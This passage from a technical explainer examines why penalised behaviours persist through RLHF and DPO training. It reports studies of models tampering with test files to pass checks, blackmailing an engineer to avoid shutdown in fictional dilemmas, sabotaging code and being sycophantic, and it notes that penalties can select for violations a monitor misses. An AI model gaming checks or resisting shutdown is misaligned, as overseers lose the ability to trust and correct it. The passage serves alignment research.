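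The experiments do not support copying human loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people typically weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the total weight on desirable examples (λ<sub>D</sub> times their number) between 1 and 4/3 times the total weight on undesirable examples (λ<sub>U</sub> times their number). With 1,000 desirable examples, 9,000 undesirable examples and λ<sub>U</sub> = 1, λ<sub>D</sub> should be between 9 and 12. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that more weight on undesirable examples may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters most.

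KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. With suitable weights for unbalanced data, it still outperformed DPO on Llama 7B after up to 90% of the desirable examples were removed. This shows that KTO can learn mainly from failures when some successes remain, but it provides little evidence about how the weights affect a rare, serious violation.

### Training on bad examples alone

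Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues go further in *Preference Optimization as Probabilistic Inference* (2024), whose method accepts good examples, bad examples or both. With bad examples alone, it maximises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\ \text{bad}}\big[\log\pi(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

The KL term here is KL(π<sub>ref</sub> ‖ π), the reverse of the one in ordinary RLHF. The usual term, KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>), barely increases when the policy drops a response. If the reference model gives a response 10% probability and the policy gives it zero, the divergence can be as low as ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11, which can't offset a penalty that grows without limit. The reversed term itself grows without limit as the policy's probability for any response the reference model produces approaches zero. Apart from a constant, it equals the loss for training the policy to imitate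 the reference model.

The two terms together imitate the reference model's whole mixture of good and bad responses and subtract the bad part, which leaves the good part. If a share f of the reference model's responses is bad and the bad examples come from that model, the subtraction is exact at β = 1/f. A larger β leaves some bad responses in place, and a smaller one subtracts more bad responses than the mixture contains, so the objective again has no maximum.

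| Share of bad responses | β | Share of bad responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 44% |
| 50% | 3 | 25% |
| 50% | 2 | 0% |
| 50% | 1 | No maximum |
| 10% | 20 | 5% |
| 10% | 10 | 0% |

The pull towards the reference model, set by the coefficient β, has to be stronger when the bad behaviour is rarer. Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that learning from bad examples alone worked as long as β was high enough. Their experiments included simulated control tasks and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

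The exact calculation assumes unlimited data. In a dataset of 10,000 bad responses, each makes up one ten-thousandth of the examples, but the reference model's probability of producing that exact text is far smaller, so no practical β can balance the penalty on it. The method therefore depends on the policy treating similar responses alike, so that imitating the reference model's other responses also keeps the probability of those in the dataset from falling too far.

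## Which penalised behaviours remain after training

The KL penalty keeps the optimal rate of any behaviour above zero, but a penalised behaviour can also survive for reasons unrelated to the optimum. The policy may never produce it during training, which leaves nothing to penalise. The penalty may have less effect as the behaviour becomes rare. Training may suppress the behaviour without removing the parts of the network that produce it. The penalty may also apply in only some of the situations where the behaviour occurs.

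### Behaviour that never appears during training

A policy that trains on its own samples can receive penalties only for responses it actually produces. If a behaviour occurs in one of every 10,000 responses, the probability that a run of 8,000 responses contains no instance is

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\Big)^{8000}\approx e^{-0.8}\approx 0.45$$

The penalty weight has no effect in a training run that contains no instances of the penalised behaviour. Most other runs contain one or two instances, so a very large weight would turn a single example into a very large update, with side effects on the rest of the policy.

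Tests after training have the same limitation. If 8,000 responses contain no instance of a behaviour, a developer can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about one in 2,700. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion prompts a day, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur a thousand times daily. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) concludes that if a behaviour must not occur even once in deployment, developers can't rely on training to make it rare enough.

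Rare behaviour is easier to penalise when a few prompts account for most of it. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance that a given prompt will elicit a behaviour. In most experiments they calculate it from the model's token probabilities, so they can measure chances far too small to show up in a handful of samples. They fit a curve to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test set and use it to predict the riskiest prompt in a larger one. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

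Developers can use the measurements behind a forecast to decide where to train, although forecasting itself does not suppress any behaviour. If a behaviour has a 5% chance of appearing in response to a prompt, about a third of groups of eight responses to that prompt will contain an instance. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that deliberately inducing many severe failures may be dangerous, even during evaluation, and that forecasts can fail when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks.

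Finding realistic examples also takes a lot of compute. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating responses that show a chosen behaviour and that the model might plausibly have produced anyway. Methods that use a special prompt or alter the model's internal activations stop improving while their output is still far from the natural distribution. Methods that retrain the model can get closer, but they need too much compute to be practical. None of the earlier training methods beats the simple baseline of fine-tuning the model on genuine examples collected by repeated sampling, and that baseline requires finding the rare examples first.

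Penalties that developers add during training have the same problem, because someone or something has to notice the behaviour first. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tests this approach with a learned reward model on counselling and creative writing. Its method, Dynalize, looks for ways the policy exploits the reward model and adds a penalty for each one. With these penalties, the policy could train for longer and gave better responses than with the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the discovered behaviours did not prevent the exploitation, and its accuracy on test data hardly changed (from 78.5% to 78.6%). According to the paper, Dynalize can't prevent reward hacking before it occurs.

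### Why rare behaviour is harder to suppress

Even when the policy does produce the behaviour, each further reduction takes longer. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a bad one with probability p and penalty P, and an acceptable one with reward 0. The expected reward is −Pp. Its gradient lowers the bad response's logit at a rate of Pp(1 − p) and raises the other's at the same rate, so the log-odds of the bad response fall at 2Pp(1 − p). A small change in log-odds changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

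$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-2P\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where t is training time, measured as the number of responses times the step size. When p is small, the factor (1 − p)² is close to one, and the solution is approximately

$$\frac{1}{p(t)}=\frac{1}{p_0}+2Pt$$

where p<sub>0</sub> is the starting probability. After long training, p is therefore roughly 1/(2Pt).

The rate at which the probability p of the bad response falls depends on p squared for two reasons. As p falls, the policy produces the response less often, so it is penalised less often. The same change in log-odds also reduces a small probability by less than a large one.

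Lowering p from 10% to 5% raises 1/p by 10, whereas lowering it from 1% to 0.5% raises 1/p by 100, so the second step takes about ten times as long (8.8 times without the approximation). Doubling the penalty halves the time each step takes, so the ratio stays the same.

The next table uses the exact equation with a penalty of 1 and a step size of 0.01 per response:

| Fall in the bad response's probability | Responses needed | Bad responses among them |
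|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 580 | 40 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 5,100 | 35 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 50,000 | 35 |
| 0.01% to 0.005% | 500,000 | 35 |

Each halving of the behaviour's rate takes about the same number of penalised examples, but when the behaviour is ten times rarer, it takes ten times as many responses to produce them. In the earlier worked example, the optimal rate under a penalty of 0.5 was 0.035%, down from 5%. At this step size, reaching that rate would take about 285,000 responses with the penalty alone, and the KL penalty would slow the last part further.

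GRPO also follows this pattern, but a larger penalty may not shorten the time, because GRPO's normalisation cancels the size of a lone penalty.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that this slow decay is unavoidable for the ordinary policy gradient when each option has its own logit, gradients are exact, rewards are between 0 and 1, and the learning rate is at most 1. After enough updates, the policy's average reward is still at least Δ²/(6t) below the best possible, where Δ is the gap between the two highest rewards and t is the number of updates. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies options that share parameters. In that setting, the shortfall also eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, but in the worst case the policy can take exponentially long to approach the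 optimum.

*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that a different update rule, natural policy gradient, reduces the shortfall by a roughly constant factor per step. This result assumes exact gradients, and a policy that learns from samples must still produce a behaviour before training can penalise it. Language models are usually trained with optimisers such as Adam, which also rescale gradients, and penalties on similar responses to other prompts may make the behaviour decline faster. The 1/t formula therefore helps explain why rare behaviours persist, but it is not an empirical law of RLHF. Penalising stored failures avoids the slowdown but can destabilise the policy.

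### Suppression without removal

A behaviour can also disappear from a model's responses while the parts of the network that produce it remain. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for these parts in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They trained it with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score from an automatic classifier fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

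To help find the source of the toxicity, a simple classifier was trained to recognise toxic text from the model's internal state. The the next step was to search for neurons whose output pointed in the same direction as the classifier's toxicity signal. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines when it becomes active, and a value vector, which it adds to the internal state. Several of the value vectors found this way promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one of these vectors from the internal state reduced the toxicity score to 0.305, which supports the view that they help cause toxic output.

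DPO hardly changed these vectors. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, meaning that it pointed in almost the same direction. Many tiny changes added up to a shift in the model's internal state that activated the toxic neurons less without removing them. When Lee and colleagues made seven of the key vectors ten times larger, the toxicity score returned to 0.458, while the model's ability to predict ordinary text stayed the same.

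Later work confirms that the changes are small but challenges the focus on a few neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the training on four models and scored toxicity with a different classifier. They then set selected neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO, to see how much of the reduction in toxicity those neurons explained.

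| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Share explained by 256 toxic neurons | Score after changing four broad groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The neurons most closely linked to toxicity explained less than a quarter of DPO's effect. Most of it came from small shifts across the network, including stronger activation of neurons that counteract toxicity. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons contributed less to the toxicity signal, and the rest contributed more. The last column groups the neurons that contributed less by their direction and original activation. Changing only these neurons reproduced most or all of DPO's effect.

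Yang and colleagues conclude that the harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring them back. For the larger models, they infer this from how small and widely spread the changes are. The direct evidence comes from GPT-2, where editing a few vectors restored the toxicity. Both groups suspect that the pull towards the reference model explains the pattern, because it discourages large changes to the policy. If so, PPO with a KL penalty may have a similar effect, although neither study tested this.

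### What penalising detected hacks achieved

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a behaviour that looked almost absent but returned quickly. In its task, the policy receives a number puzzle in one file and a test for the solution in another. It can pass the test by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. The training reward depends on whether the test passes, while a separate exact check measures how often the policy solves the puzzle.

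Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues trained several models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which contained tampering. The models almost never tampered at the start of reinforcement learning, but many were doing so within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's tampering rate reached 96% in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the tampered solutions from the supervised data, this model's rate stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning. The low starting rate therefore did not show whether the model had learned to tamper.

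They then kept the contaminated data and penalised tampering during reinforcement learning. A genuine solution earned 1, a failure earned 0, and a detected hack earned 1 minus a penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Tampering fell below 20% with every penalty, and larger penalties worked better. The share of puzzles the policy really solved kept rising. Instructions not to tamper suppressed tampering faster but damaged the model's honest performance, and with the stricter instructions the model ended up solving no puzzles. Removing the bad examples before training worked best, with about 78% of puzzles solved.

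The penalties left an incentive to tamper, because even a heavily penalised hack earned more than a failure. With a penalty of 0.75, a hack earned 0.25, so an honest attempt had a higher expected reward only if it had more than a 25% chance of success. With a penalty of 0.25, it needed more than a 75% chance. GRPO's normalisation could weaken the penalty further. If a group contains seven failures and one hack, the hack gets an advantage of +2.65 whether it earns 0.25 or the full reward of 1, assuming equal scores for formatting. On puzzles that the policy could almost never solve, training would reinforce tampering as strongly as if there were no penalty.

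The tampering that remained is therefore not clear evidence that penalties become less effective as a behaviour becomes rare. Scoring a detected hack below an ordinary failure would be a better test. The detector in this experiment was also unusually reliable, because every hack required changing a file and a simple comparison could reveal the change. With an imperfect monitor, a penalty can select for the violations that the monitor misses.

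### Penalties that cover only some situations

Training may suppress a behaviour in the situations where it applies a penalty, but not in others. A limit on average harm can hide this gap, since safe responses offset the harmful ones. Developers can't close every gap in advance because, as *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) notes, nobody can list all real requirements. The policy therefore has to generalise from the rules it encounters in training.

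Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its Claude 4 models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why models sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, when they worked autonomously in fictional dilemmas. Most of Claude 4's safety training had been RLHF on ordinary chats without tools. The paper concludes that this had been enough for models that people mainly used for chat, but not for models that act through tools.

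To test this explanation, Anthropic ran a smaller version of its post-training, focused on alignment data, on a smaller model. *Teaching Claude why* reports that the rate of harmful actions fell only slightly and levelled off early. More of the same training would probably not have eliminated the harmful actions.

Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model faced dilemmas similar to those in their tests and avoided the harmful action. The rate of harmful actions in the tests fell from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

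A low rate of misbehaviour on such tests can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on these dilemmas. Most of these experiments used supervised examples, so they show the effect of narrow coverage more than that of penalties. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards.

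*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more types of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, by frontier models acting as agents in new situations. We cannot tell from these cases whether the developers had penalised similar behaviour in training.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, test the effect of context more directly. They penalised a model for complying with harmful requests in one context and rewarded it for doing so in another. Compliance stayed low in the first context and rose sharply in the second. Earlier training on a written set of principles, including one against causing harm, slowed the rise but did not prevent it. This shows that a policy can learn to limit a penalised behaviour to the contexts where it is still rewarded. Because ordinary training would rarely reward harmful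 compliance this directly, the experiment does not show how often such a split arises by accident.

### When penalties generalise

Penalties can also reduce behaviour that training never punished directly. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO on toxic and non-toxic English text, then tested the models in 17 languages. For each prompt, they sampled 25 continuations and checked whether any were toxic. For mGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter multilingual model, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

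The effect was weaker in larger models. The share fell from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 56.8% to 23.2% for Aya-23 8B. Li and colleagues think this was because they updated less than 2% of the parameters in the larger models but all of them in mGPT. The reduction in toxicity also varied by language, and for mGPT it was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

Training against toxicity in English probably reduces it in other languages by making toxic neurons less active, without removing them. Many of these neurons respond to toxic prompts in several languages, so reducing their activation in English also reduces it elsewhere. This suggests that a penalty carries over when the behaviour depends on the same internal features in both settings. How well it carries over varies by type of harm. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training models to refuse malicious requests transferred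 poorly between languages.

Penalties can also carry over from one kind of reward hacking to another. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a detector for reward hacking and uses it to reduce the hacking during policy training. It studies excessive length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and exploiting tests in coding tasks. Sycophancy fell from 72.4% to 42.1% with mitigation trained only on length, and the average response fell from 347 to 178 tokens with mitigation trained only on sycophancy. The detector transferred less well to coding, which needed its own data.

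In the number-puzzle experiments, the penalty for tampering also had an effect on other coding tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained Qwen model problems from two programming benchmarks, where cheating meant writing code to match the visible tests instead of solving the problem. They counted cheating only among solutions that passed those tests:

| Benchmark | Trained without a penalty | Trained with a penalty |
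|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 38% | 15% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 14% | 3% |

Training had penalised changes to files, yet this different form of cheating also became less common. Its rate on HumanEval was still above the original model's 3%, so the penalty only partly prevented cheating from spreading.

Varied training situations can help safety training carry over to new settings. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to chat-based reinforcement learning on harmful requests. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools did not help answer them, but harmful actions in tests of autonomous behaviour declined somewhat faster than with the simpler chats. In a supervised experiment, a small dataset of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked as well on these tests as a dataset 28 times larger that resembled the tests. The resulting model also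 did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour.

These gains may not survive later training. In Anthropic's experiments, the effects of constitutional training persisted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness, but Khursheed and colleagues cite other cases in which training for general abilities or on a small amount of conflicting data erased the effects of alignment training. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that devised training methods to correct ten types of failure. Anthropic calls the results an early positive signal but did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
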